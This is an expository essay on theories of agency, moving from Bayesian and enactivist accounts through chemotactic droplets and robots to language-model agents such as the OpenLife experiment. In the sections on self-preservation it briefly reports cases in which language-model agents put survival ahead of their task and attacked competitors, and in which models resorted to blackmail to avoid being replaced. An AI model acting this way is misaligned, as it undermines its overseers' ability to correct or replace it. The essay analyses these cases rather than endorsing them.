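Simon McGregor's *The Bayesian Stance* (2017) gives equations for something like Dennett's intentional stance. They represent beliefs as probabilities and goals as preferences among outcomes, and they can apply to a system that does nothing to maintain itself.

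In such a description, different combinations of beliefs and preferences can explain the same choice. An agent that goes right may believe that food is four times as likely there as on the left, or it may believe the two are equally likely but value a meal on the right four times as much. The ratio of expected values is the same, so we cannot tell from the choice alone which explanation is correct. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) showed that every system of the kind it considers has some interpretation in terms of belief-like and desire-like states, though the interpretation may be trivial, such as treating a rock as indifferent to everything that happens.

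It is harder for a system to fit a *particular* set of beliefs. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) sets out what a consistent interpretation requires. An interpretation map assigns each internal state a probability distribution over hidden states of the world. Whenever an input changes the system's internal state, the new distribution must be the one Bayes' rule gives.

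A hypothetical cell has a chemical counter that goes up by one when the cell senses nutrient and down by one when it does not. If the cell senses nutrient with probability 0.8 in a rich medium and 0.2 in a poor one, we can read a count of $n$ as odds of $4^n$ to 1 that the medium is rich. At a count of 2, the odds are 16 to 1. If the cell senses nutrient again, the count becomes 3 and the odds become 64 to 1, as Bayes' rule requires. But if the counter sticks at 2, the odds stay at 16 to 1 when they should have risen, and the interpretation fails.

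This improves on Friston's derivation, which set the encoded belief equal to the true posterior. Here the system's own changes must update the belief, and we can check whether they do. A system that passes this check can still be interpreted as having different sets of beliefs. If we took the two probabilities to be 0.9 and 0.1, we could read the same counter as odds of $9^n$ to 1. Even the sticking counter has a consistent interpretation in which it learns nothing from its inputs. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, accept that the stance is optional and that a system generally has many interpretations as an agent.

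*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) extends the approach to regulation, which Ashby had studied. Whenever a system successfully regulates its environment or its own condition, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment, though these may again be trivial. Requiring consistency can therefore rule out a bad interpretation of what a system believes, but it can't distinguish a counter in a cell from one in a washing machine or show whose purposes the counting serves.

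### Goals against mechanisms

If every system has some goal-based description, we can ask whether that description is better than the alternatives. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) describe a device by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent by what it is trying to achieve. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate, from a system's behaviour alone, the probability that it is a device or an agent, and illustrate this with an object that moves around a small grid.

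Suppose we move a lamp five times, and an insect turns towards it each time. Each turn has a probability of 0.9 if the insect is trying to reach the lamp, and 0.25 if it is a device that turns at random in one of four directions. If we thought these two descriptions equally likely at first, the odds are now $(0.9/0.25)^5$, or about 605 to 1, in favour of the first. But each turn also has a probability of 0.9 if the insect is a device that steers towards the brighter side. The five turns don't favour either the first description or this one, so the odds between them are the same as before the test.

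MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use random choice as the baseline instead. Roughly, they measure how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal with some degree of reliability. If a mouse always goes to whichever of two boxes holds cheese, the assumption improves prediction by 1 bit per choice. If the mouse picks the right box 80 per cent of the time, the improvement is 0.28 bits, and at 50 per cent there is none.

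The two comparisons give different results for Dennett's lectern. If we model the lectern as free to stay put or move in any of four directions, the goal of staying put predicts its behaviour perfectly and beats random choice by 2.3 bits each time. A mechanical rule that the lectern stays where it is predicts equally well, so Orseau and colleagues' method gives no reason to prefer the explanation that uses a goal.

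Both methods can separate behaviour that responds to an outcome from behaviour that happens to produce it, especially if someone moves the lamp or the cheese. Neither tests where the goal came from, so a torpedo that follows a dodging ship may score as well as a cat that follows a mouse. The cyberneticists of 1943 would have welcomed that result, but Jonas would not have.

### Four conditions and a dispute about agency

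López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, return to self-maintenance. They start from Rosen's idea that an organism makes whatever drives its own processes. They add sensing and response, and emphasise that an organism's parts act, wear out and get replaced at different speeds. They then remove one relation after another from this scheme to work out which abilities depend on which relations, and this leads them to distinguish four conditions. They don't treat these as successive evolutionary stages, since a system may have some of the underlying features without the others.

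| Condition | What the system does | What falls short | Proposed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Makes and maintains the constraints it needs, using matter and energy from outside | A flame or a vortex | It restores a constraint after someone interrupts it |
| Goal-directedness | Favours changes that keep it viable | A goal from a designer, or settling to equilibrium | It compensates for disturbances in ways that preserve viability |
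| Agency | Adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in advance, through processes it maintains itself | Feedback with variables that someone else fixed | Disrupting its internal states impairs its adaptive action |
| Open-endedness | Changes what it can sense, do or need | Adjustment within a fixed repertoire | It gains new ways of sensing and acting and remains viable |

They also propose numerical measures. One, the Semantic Closure Index, is the share of a system's signal-interpreting structures that the system itself produces, with each structure weighted by its importance for viability. Suppose a cell relies on three such structures with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and a laboratory supplies the one weighted 2. The cell scores 0.8. A gas boiler makes none of its own sensors, so it scores 0. The difference in scores captures the distinction Di Paolo needed between a boiler with frost protection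 and a bacterium.

An observer must still decide what counts as inside the system and how much each structure matters. López-Díaz and Gershenson ask researchers to declare these choices in advance and to check whether the result holds under other reasonable choices. This is a sensible way to handle the problem that Kolchinsky and Wolpert left open.

Their measure of anticipation is less satisfactory. The first version measures how much a system's internal states help predict its actions when its present conditions and relevant history are already known. If a biologist includes the last few seconds in the history of *E. coli*, the cell's own record of them adds nothing to her prediction. A later version predicts the cell's future viability from present variables alone and also tests whether disrupting the internal states does specific harm. The cell's record may well improve this prediction,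 and mutants that cannot form the record are bad at climbing gradients. The same cell could therefore fail the first version and pass the later one, and it would pass by remembering, without any separate ability to anticipate.

In *Biological Agency: A Concept Without a Research Program*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) examine claims that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They find no evidence that this perspective could advance experimental research. They think complex feedback mechanisms, which evolved by natural selection and work at several scales, explain the same phenomena better.

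López-Díaz and Gershenson answer that an agent must also make its own means of measurement and control, and that experiments could find this condition missing. In 2025, Katla and colleagues reported synthetic polymer vesicles that grow and reproduce without being alive. López-Díaz and Gershenson say their measures would be too permissive if these vesicles scored as strong agents.

This answers the objection that agency is untestable better than it answers the objection that agency is unnecessary. Without using the word "agency", a biologist could find out whether a cell rebuilds its receptors, and she would be describing a feedback mechanism of the kind DiFrisco and Gawne have in mind. López-Díaz and Gershenson call their programme preliminary, and their verdicts on vesicles, slime moulds and other systems are expectations that nobody has yet tested with the full set of measures.

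Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, take a more moderate position. They distinguish whether a system is a candidate for goal-directedness from whether explaining it by goals is useful. Explanations in terms of goals can be shorter and take less computation than step-by-step ones, and they can suggest hypotheses about how a system works, though they risk leaving things out. The 1943 conjecture about the cerebellum is one such hypothesis. But an explanation's usefulness to a scientist doesn't show that the goal is the system's own. Explaining a torpedo's path by its target is also useful, even though the target is the navy's.

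### Droplets that solve mazes

Chemists can make oil droplets whose movement resembles searching. In *Fatty Acid Chemistry at the Oil-Water Interface*, Hanczyc, Toyota and colleagues (2007) loaded oil droplets with a precursor that reacts with water to form a soap-like fatty acid. As the reaction proceeds at the surface, fluid circulates inside the droplet and brings up fresh precursor, which keeps the reaction going. The droplets moved by themselves for a sustained period, and in a chemical gradient they moved in a definite direction.

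In *Maze Solving by Chemotactic Droplets*, Lagzi, Soh and colleagues (2010) put droplets in a maze filled with alkaline solution and placed acid at one exit. The droplets took the shortest path to the acid. In *Dynamics of Chemotactic Droplets in Salt Concentration Gradients*, Čejková, Novák and colleagues (2014) made droplets of decanol, an oily alcohol, that moved towards salt. These droplets could reverse direction repeatedly, choose the stronger of two gradients, and carry and release a chemical cargo.

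A droplet that always takes the shorter way at a two-way junction scores a full bit for the goal of reaching the acid on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. The same behaviour is weaker evidence of a goal in Orseau and colleagues' comparison, because the rule "move towards more acid" predicts the same turns. The acid spreads along the channels, so a droplet that follows the gradient also follows the shortest path. We could separate the two descriptions by placing the acid behind a barrier with pores too small for the droplet. A gradient-follower would get stuck against the barrier, as *E. coli* probably would, while something that knew the maze and wanted the acid would go round.

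Semantic information gives a stranger result, which depends on how we define viability. The 2007 droplets leave their products behind as they move into fresh solution. Suppose each starts with 60 units of precursor and uses 2 a minute in fresh solution, but only half a unit a minute when stuck in its own waste. If we scramble the relation between the droplets' direction and their waste, some turn back and stall. After 20 minutes, the undisturbed droplets are still moving and the stalled ones are not. After an hour, the undisturbed droplets have run out of precursor, while the stalled ones have half of theirs left. Steering away from waste is good for a droplet if viability means moving at 20 minutes, but bad if it means having precursor left after an hour.

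*The Physics of Life* (2025) proposes testing semantic information on synthetic cells and on active matter, which is made of units that use energy to move. Droplets would be a good place to start, because an experimenter can rotate them and time how long they last.

Martin Hanczyc and Takashi Ikegami argued in *Chemical Basis for Minimal Cognition* (2010) that feedback in such droplets could be a basis for self-regulation and perhaps for an extension of autopoiesis. The reaction and the circulation do sustain each other, as the processes in a flame do. By López-Díaz and Gershenson's criteria, however, the droplet is not autonomous, because it cannot replace the precursor that the chemist put in. Here are the likely verdicts on the droplet and the three older examples:

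| Test | Thermostat | Candle flame | Droplet | *E. coli* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information needed for survival | None | Little, on the usual choices | Depends on the time and on what counts as viable | Yes, where food is scarce |
| Consistent reading as a reasoner | Yes, among others | Yes, perhaps only a trivial one | Yes, among others | Yes, among others |
| Goal against simple mechanism | Close | Mechanism | Close | Close |
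| Makes its own constraints | No | Hardly | Hardly | Yes |

The tests that ignore self-maintenance do not distinguish the droplet from the bacterium. Measuring semantic information might distinguish them, but only because the droplet cannot refuel. If a chemist placed fresh precursor wherever there was acid, and droplets absorbed the precursor on arrival, finding the acid would keep a droplet moving and supplied. The droplet would then need its information about the acid as a forager needs information about food, although the chemist would still be making everything the droplet lived on.

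## Robots and language models, 2003 to 2026

The chemist in the last example had to make everything the droplet lived on, and a robot's parts likewise come from a factory. Those parts would last for years even if the robot never moved. In *Organismically-Inspired Robotics* (2003), Di Paolo argued that this is why robots have no purposes of their own. He argued that a light-seeking robot can have a body and a closed loop between its sensors and motors and still have nothing at stake in reaching the light. Many roboticists had hoped that these two features would give a machine real goals.

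Di Paolo drew on experiments he had published in 2000, which revived Ashby's idea of a second feedback loop. His simulated robots had two light sensors and a network of artificial neurons whose connections changed only when a neuron's activity left a set range. Over many generations, he selected robots that approached lights and also kept their neurons within that range. He then swapped the robots' left and right sensors, which had never happened to their ancestors. The robots turned away from the lights at first, but eventually their connections changed and they could approach lights again.

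The recovery is impressive because Di Paolo had not selected for it. But staying out of range does not harm an artificial neuron, and approaching lights was linked to internal stability only because he had rewarded both.

In 2009 Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke drew two design principles from enactivist theory. According to *The Problem of Meaning*, the first is that engineers should create the conditions for an agent to produce and sustain its own precarious identity, rather than build that identity directly. The second is that the agent should be adaptive, so that it turns away from situations that would destroy it.

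Froese and Ziemke hoped to avoid the relevance problem, an old difficulty in artificial intelligence. A robot that stores ten thousand facts about a kitchen has to work out which ones matter when a pan catches fire, and it can't check them all. An organism's needs already make some things stand out to it, so an agent with needs might not have to search through every fact.

Engineers have found it hard to build machines that physically produce themselves. Many enactivists therefore turned to Di Paolo's 2003 proposal to build robots with self-sustaining habits. *The Problem of Meaning* calls this property sensorimotor autonomy.

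### Habits that keep themselves going

Egbert and Barandiaran simulated such a robot in *Modeling Habits as Self-Sustaining Patterns of Sensorimotor Behavior* (2014). As the robot moves, its controller stores points, each of which records a combination of sensor readings and motor settings and the direction in which it was changing. When the robot comes near the same combination again, the point pushes the motors to change as they did before. Each point has a weight that determines how hard it pushes. The weight falls steadily and recovers only while the robot is near the recorded combination.

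Suppose a point loses 1 unit of weight every second and gains 10 units for each second the robot spends near it. If the robot circles a lamp every 20 seconds and spends 3 seconds of each lap near the point, the point gains 30 units and loses 20, so the habit gets stronger with every lap. If a box on the floor lengthens each lap to 40 seconds, the point still gains 30 units but loses 40, so the habit fades and another may replace it.

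Under some conditions, the simulated robot settled into habits, which were patterns of behavior that kept themselves going. These habits depended on the controller, the body and the surroundings together, and different surroundings led to different habits. Egbert and Barandiaran wrote the rule for storing points but did not specify what the robot should end up doing.

The obvious objection is that preserving a habit may not preserve the robot, which might circle the lamp until its battery is flat. People's habits can also work against their survival, as smoking does. Barandiaran accepts that habits can have norms of their own. In his view, people are a mesh of habits as well as living bodies, and some of their goals come from preserving that mesh. A philosopher who struggles to get a sentence right is maintaining her life as a philosopher, even though her metabolism doesn't depend on the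 sentence. This view accounts for many human goals that are unrelated to survival and that metabolism alone never explained well.

But it may also give goals to too many things. People cross a field where the grass is already flat, and their feet keep it flat. If they stopped, the grass would grow back. The path sustains itself much as the robot's habit does, and nobody thinks the path has goals. Enactivists can answer that agency requires a network of habits that support one another, as when cycling to work helps someone sleep, and sleeping well gets her up early enough to cycle. A single loop around a lamp is not such a network. The loop also lacks adaptivity, because nothing in the controller acts to restore a weight when it falls.

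### The enactivist case against language models

Language models have no body that could form habits of this kind. They learn to predict the next word in large amounts of text, and developers then train them further to hold conversations and carry out tasks. In 2024 Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann argued that people mistake this engineering achievement for a mastery of language. They attributed the mistake to two assumptions: that a language is a complete thing a model could capture, and that data can contain all of it. On their enactive view, language is something people do together, and it depends on embodiment, participation and precariousness.

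One of their illustrations is algospeak, the vocabulary people invent to get past automatic moderation on social media, such as "unalive" for "kill". A model can learn to write "unalive", but the people who coined such words were trying not to lose their accounts or their audience.

The education researcher Stephen Downes objected that he knows nobody who thinks language models are complete in either sense. He is probably right that few people would say so. But the argument from precariousness doesn't depend on either assumption, because even a model that captured every sentence ever spoken would have nothing at stake when it produced language.

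Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, make the case in more detail by applying the three conditions for agency that Barandiaran helped formulate in 2009. For the individuality condition, they find it hard even to say what the system is. It could be the text passing through the model, the fixed mathematical operations that transform the text, or the chips that carry them out. The chips work the same way whatever they compute. None of the three produces itself, and people maintain them all.

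On normativity, Barandiaran and Almendros point out that a model's standard of success in training is a loss function, which measures how far its predictions are from the correct ones. Engineers choose this function, and the model does not deteriorate if it scores badly. They also say that a model can often find the errors in its answer if someone asks, but never notices them otherwise. That evidence is now out of date, as their own description of newer systems suggests, because developers build self-checking into "reasoning" models, which can correct themselves without being asked. The main argument still holds, because the standard these models use to correct themselves came from their developers.

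They conclude that chatbots only partly show interactional asymmetry. A chatbot is mostly reactive because it produces text only when prompted. But each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so it partly directs its own behavior. It does this to a much greater degree when engineers give it a memory, tools and instructions to make plans.

### A library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros call a language model an "interlocutor automaton" or a "library-that-talks" rather than an agent. They distinguish actions, whose purpose comes from the agent, from operations, whose purpose comes from outside. They use "task" for something that a person can do as an action and a machine can do as an operation, such as summarising a report. The model's operations look purposeful because people wrote the training text for their own purposes, and because later training kept the results within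 limits that people find sensible.

They treat the model's intentionality as derived, like that of a road map, but more steps removed from any person. The model derives its intentionality from its training text, whose own intentionality was already derived. When the model writes out a plan and then follows it, its later words derive their intentionality from the plan, which adds another step.

This explains how the output can make sense although the model has no aims. But learning from other people what words are about can't by itself make intentionality derived, since children learn that way too. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that words matter to a child who is hungry or wants her mother. The argument would then depend on needs again, rather than on how the model was trained.

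Barandiaran and Almendros also think that people and models together can form a new kind of agency. Someone answering an email may accept a sentence that a model suggests before she has decided what to say. They call this "midtended" agency because the model helps form the intention. Otto's notebook, by comparison, only holds the address of a place he already wants to visit. Noller (2025) likewise treats language models as parts of extended human agency and not as autonomous moral subjects.

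*Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) examines conversations between people and language models. When two people talk, they make sense of things together, which enactivists call participatory sense-making. The essay argues that talking with a model does not qualify, but is still a distributed form of sense-making, which it calls "susceptive". Because the model lacks real linguistic agency, the person has to do more of the interpretive work that sustains the exchange. Researchers could check part of this by comparing who repairs misunderstandings in conversations with people and with models.

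### A prediction that failed

Enactivists and other theorists of embodied cognition had long thought that no system without a living being's perspective could use language as well as language models now do. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* argues that they must now accept either that language models make sense of things without living bodies, or that using language this well never required sense-making.

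The essay accepts the first option, that models are a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker with a technological embodiment. It criticises the chapter on cognition in a 2024 book by Adam Frank, Marcelo Gleiser and Thompson, who hold that no AI system comes close to realising relevance. According to *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, that claim was persuasive in large part because earlier systems had failed. The essay rejects the second option because separating competence from sense-making would undermine Thompson and his co-authors' view that human cognition is closely tied to lived experience.

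The second option seems easier to accept. Chess programs beat every human player without caring who wins, and nobody concludes from this that people don't care either. There may be two ways to become good at the same thing. But enactivists do lose their argument that older machines were bad at judging relevance because they had no needs. A machine that has no needs but can usually tell what is relevant in a kitchen fire shows that having needs is not the only way to judge relevance.

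The idea of a library that talks suggests another answer, that fluent language did require sense-making, but the people who wrote the text did it. If so, we would expect models to struggle in situations that no text describes. New puzzle games whose rules a player has to discover by playing would be a fair test. A model that learned such games as readily as people do might still owe its sense of relevance to human writers, but it would be applying that sense to situations very different from any those writers described.

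### Watching and acting

In *Generating Meaning* (2024), Giovanni Pezzulo, Thomas Parr, Paul Cisek, Clark and Friston argued that organisms and language models differ in how they get their generative models. An organism learns by acting, and its model has to predict and control how its actions affect its senses, whereas generative AI learns passively from data that others collected. In their view, real understanding depends on constantly testing a model by intervening in the world.

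A barometer shows why intervening helps. Someone who only watches it may learn that storms follow when the needle drops. If she can also push the needle down, she will find that this brings no storm and learn that the needle doesn't cause the weather.

Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a system that has learned the order of traffic lights from video. It can predict that red follows yellow, but has no basis for working out what to do when the light breaks or someone needs to stop the traffic. The example is a strong objection to systems trained only on video, but a weaker one to a language model, which has been trained on text about broken traffic lights and crossing buttons and can describe what to do. The model has learned from other people's interventions without making any itself. Engineers can also let it act by giving it tools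 and feeding back the results. Passive and active learning do differ, but engineers can reduce the difference without building a system that maintains itself.

### Can training give a machine goals?

If acting and learning from the results is what matters, some machines already have goals. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued for this view in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022). In supervised learning, a system compares each output with a correct answer and adjusts itself to come closer. In reinforcement learning, it adjusts itself according to the rewards that follow its actions, including delayed ones. Suppose a warehouse robot can turn left for 1 point immediately, or turn right for nothing now and 3 points at the next junction. A reinforcement learner can learn to turn right, because its learning depends on where each turn leads. Butlin concluded that reinforcement learners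 are agents and that systems trained only by supervised learning are not. He later argued in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024) that reinforcement learners that also search ahead using a model of their surroundings may act for reasons.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Leonard Dung describes agency as a profile with five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct effects on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. Metabolism is not among them. A chess program would score well on planning but poorly on direct effects.

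Both accounts are functionalist because they define agency by what a system can do rather than what it is made of. Butlin's account resembles teleosemantics in one respect, since past success explains why the system now acts as it does.

Rafiee and Sutton explain why an enactivist would not be satisfied. They ask whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour and, separately, whether the standards come from the system itself. For supervised learners, the answer to both questions is no. A reinforcement learner can evaluate how well it is doing over a whole course of action, but a person wrote its reward function. Rafiee and Sutton class language models with supervised learners because they imitate human text. By their own reasoning, that classification is too simple for models that developers have also trained by reinforcement, as Barandiaran and Almendros describe. The standards still come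 from outside the system in every case.

### Sheepdogs and sockets

Suppose developers reward a robot for keeping its battery charged until it will push past almost any obstacle to reach a socket. An enactivist may say the developers imposed this drive from outside, but no organism chose its first drives either. For example, natural selection gave *E. coli* the receptors that draw it towards galactose.

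A drive can belong to an animal even though people put it there for their own ends. Breeders chose dogs that would round up sheep for farmers, but a border collie still wants to herd, to the point of rounding up children. So a drive that a developer gives a system could still be the system's own, even though a developer, unlike natural selection, has a purpose in mind.

Enactivists have a better argument, which doesn't depend on where the drive came from. If the effect of a bacterium's receptors is reversed, the bacterium will swim away from food and starve. If the robot's reward is reversed, the robot will avoid sockets and stop. Neither reversal changes what the system needs in order to keep going. But the starved bacterium breaks down, while the robot can run again once someone plugs it in. If this difference is what matters, training does not disqualify a drive for self-preservation.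 The robot's drive fails to qualify because the charge only keeps the robot running, whereas the bacterium uses its food to rebuild itself.

The question has become practical because language models sometimes act to preserve themselves. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 simulation in which agents built on language models, when short of resources, put survival before their assigned task and attacked competitors. It also cites tests by the AI company Anthropic in which models resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. Since people who fear death wrote much of the training text, such behaviour is weak evidence that the model has anything at stake.

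Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, imagine a machine that begs to go on existing while sharing a plug with a premature baby's incubator. They say it is permissible to unplug the machine, because a living, self-producing body is the necessary physical sign of a conscious subject. Their conclusion is about consciousness and rests on a form of idealism, the view that experience is more fundamental than matter. Someone could accept all of this and still agree with Butlin that the machine has goals.

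### Putting needs into the reward

Another approach is to make the machine's reward depend on its own condition. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, takes the idea from interoception, the body's sensing of its own internal state. An interoceptive machine would have to meet four measurable requirements:

- It keeps estimates of its own condition, such as its energy, temperature or uncertainty.
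- It holds these variables within bounds when something disturbs them.
- It changes how it learns, explores or decides as its uncertainty changes.
- It changes its subgoals when its internal state goes wrong.

In the simplest version, the machine's reward is

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda c$$

where $c$ measures how far the internal variables have left their preferred ranges and $\lambda$ is the importance of that cost. Candia-Rivera suggests that this may prevent success at a task from making up for serious internal damage. Subtraction alone can't guarantee that. Suppose a delivery is worth 10 points, overheating a motor gives a $c$ of 4, and $\lambda$ is 2. The robot gets $10 - 8 = 2$ points for ruining its motor and nothing for waiting, so it delivers the parcel. Raising $\lambda$ to 3 makes the total −2, and the robot waits, until someone offers 15 points for a parcel. A bacterium has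 no comparable exchange rate, because no amount of success elsewhere makes up for a burst membrane.

The designer also chooses the ranges and the value of $\lambda$. Candia-Rivera says that embodied AI acts without genuine concern because its designers impose its objectives, and does not claim to have removed this dependence on the designer. The four requirements test how a machine regulates itself, and a machine could meet them all without having a stake in the result.

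### Earning a living

Masumori and colleagues tried to give language-model agents a reason to keep themselves going. In the spring of 2026 they released six agents that could write, post, run programs and take payments on the internet. Each had a long-term memory and no assigned task. Each agent paid for its use of the underlying language model from a budget, and counted as dead when the money ran out.

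The agents started with a fixed balance of $600. None of them earned enough to survive on, so from 9 May the researchers paid a basic income of $15 a day. The only commercial success came in mid-June, when an agent called sami sold a book of its essays to a stranger for $5, enough for eight hours at $15 a day.

Masumori and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the agents, which were good at solving problems they were given but much worse at finding problems whose solution would keep them going. They also attribute it to the internet, where phone checks and similar barriers keep agents from opening accounts or earning money. So the agents had to act to keep themselves going, but most of what they did had little effect on whether they succeeded. For example, scrambling sami's information about the market for essays would have made little difference to how long it lasted.

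Other results are more encouraging. The agents were almost entirely reactive at first, but later most of their messages on the chat platform Discord were spontaneous, meaning nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes. In early April, the spontaneous messages of different agents were almost indistinguishable. They later became easier to tell apart, although the agents continued to sound alike in conversation.

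A change in the agents' instructions could explain the rise in spontaneous activity more simply than a will to live. The software's original instructions described the agents as personal assistants with no independent goals and prohibited them from pursuing self-preservation. In late April the researchers deleted these instructions and described the agents as "artificial life, living in the real world". Spontaneous activity then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the new description from anything that emerged by itself. A useful control would be agents with the same description and an unlimited budget, to test whether the limited budget causes the talk about survival.

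One agent accepted a key for an online service from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent the email. After this and a similar lapse, the agents began to record how far they trusted each contact and to verify results for themselves. Bickhard requires that a system be able to detect its own errors and learn from them, and by that standard the agents did better than *E. coli* does with fucose. This is some evidence that the agents have states that can be wrong, although the case that they have needs is weak.

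The agents also did better than a chatbot on interactional asymmetry. At first, a timer woke them every five minutes, which used up most of the daily budget. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let each agent set it. An agent that sets its next waking time is itself changing how it interacts with the world, as the 2009 definition requires.

### Is an OpenLife agent precarious?

An agent that runs out of money stops. Its memory and the files that describe its character stay on a disk, and the language model stays on a company's servers. If someone pays a month later, the agent can restart and read its notes.

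Being able to stop and restart doesn't distinguish an OpenLife agent from a living cell, because bacteria can do it too. Lenski's laboratory keeps frozen samples of its *E. coli* and can revive them years later. But a thawed cell has to keep rebuilding its enzymes and membrane or it will fall apart, whereas a running agent could leave its files alone for a year and they would be no worse. The agent uses electricity, but not to make or repair the computers. The researchers could also keep the agent from dying by deleting the rule about budgets and paying the bill, while nobody can remove a cell's need for energy.

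The agent's body, if it has one, is therefore not precarious in the enactivist sense. Masumori and colleagues claim neither closure nor autopoiesis. The case for precariousness is stronger for the agent's preoccupations. Background processes keep reweighting and pruning its memory, and use what remains to propose changes to the files the agent reads whenever it wakes. The agent then acts on those files and produces new memories. A preoccupation that stopped influencing the agent's actions might gradually disappear, like a habit in Egbert and Barandiaran's robot.

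Researchers could test this by deleting one of sami's long-standing concerns from its files but not from its memory, then checking whether the concern returns. López-Díaz and Gershenson likewise propose that a system gives evidence of autonomy when it restores a constraint that someone has interrupted. If the concern returned, the agent would be maintaining a pattern of its own, but the software that restored it would still come from the researchers and would not wear out.

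### Machines that rebuild themselves

Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, think engineers should copy more of what living things did before they had brains. Two of their five design principles are that a machine should assemble itself from active components and continually reconstruct its abilities. These principles are illustrated by a newt's kidney tubule, whose wall normally has eight to ten cells in cross-section. If experimenters enlarge the cells by giving them extra copies of the genome, fewer cells build a tube of the same shape. When the cells are enormous, a single cell bends around on itself, leaving a channel in the middle.

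Pezzulo and Levin define intelligence as reaching the same result by different mechanisms, as the newt's cells do. They measure a system by its "cognitive light cone", roughly the size in space and time of the largest goal it can pursue. By "goal" they mean only a preferred state towards which a system steers, as the cyberneticists did. A thermostat therefore has a very small light cone, and the measure does not show whose goal the thermostat is pursuing. An agent that spends a week compiling a book pursues a larger goal than a bacterium that follows sugar for a few minutes, but only the bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself while it does so.
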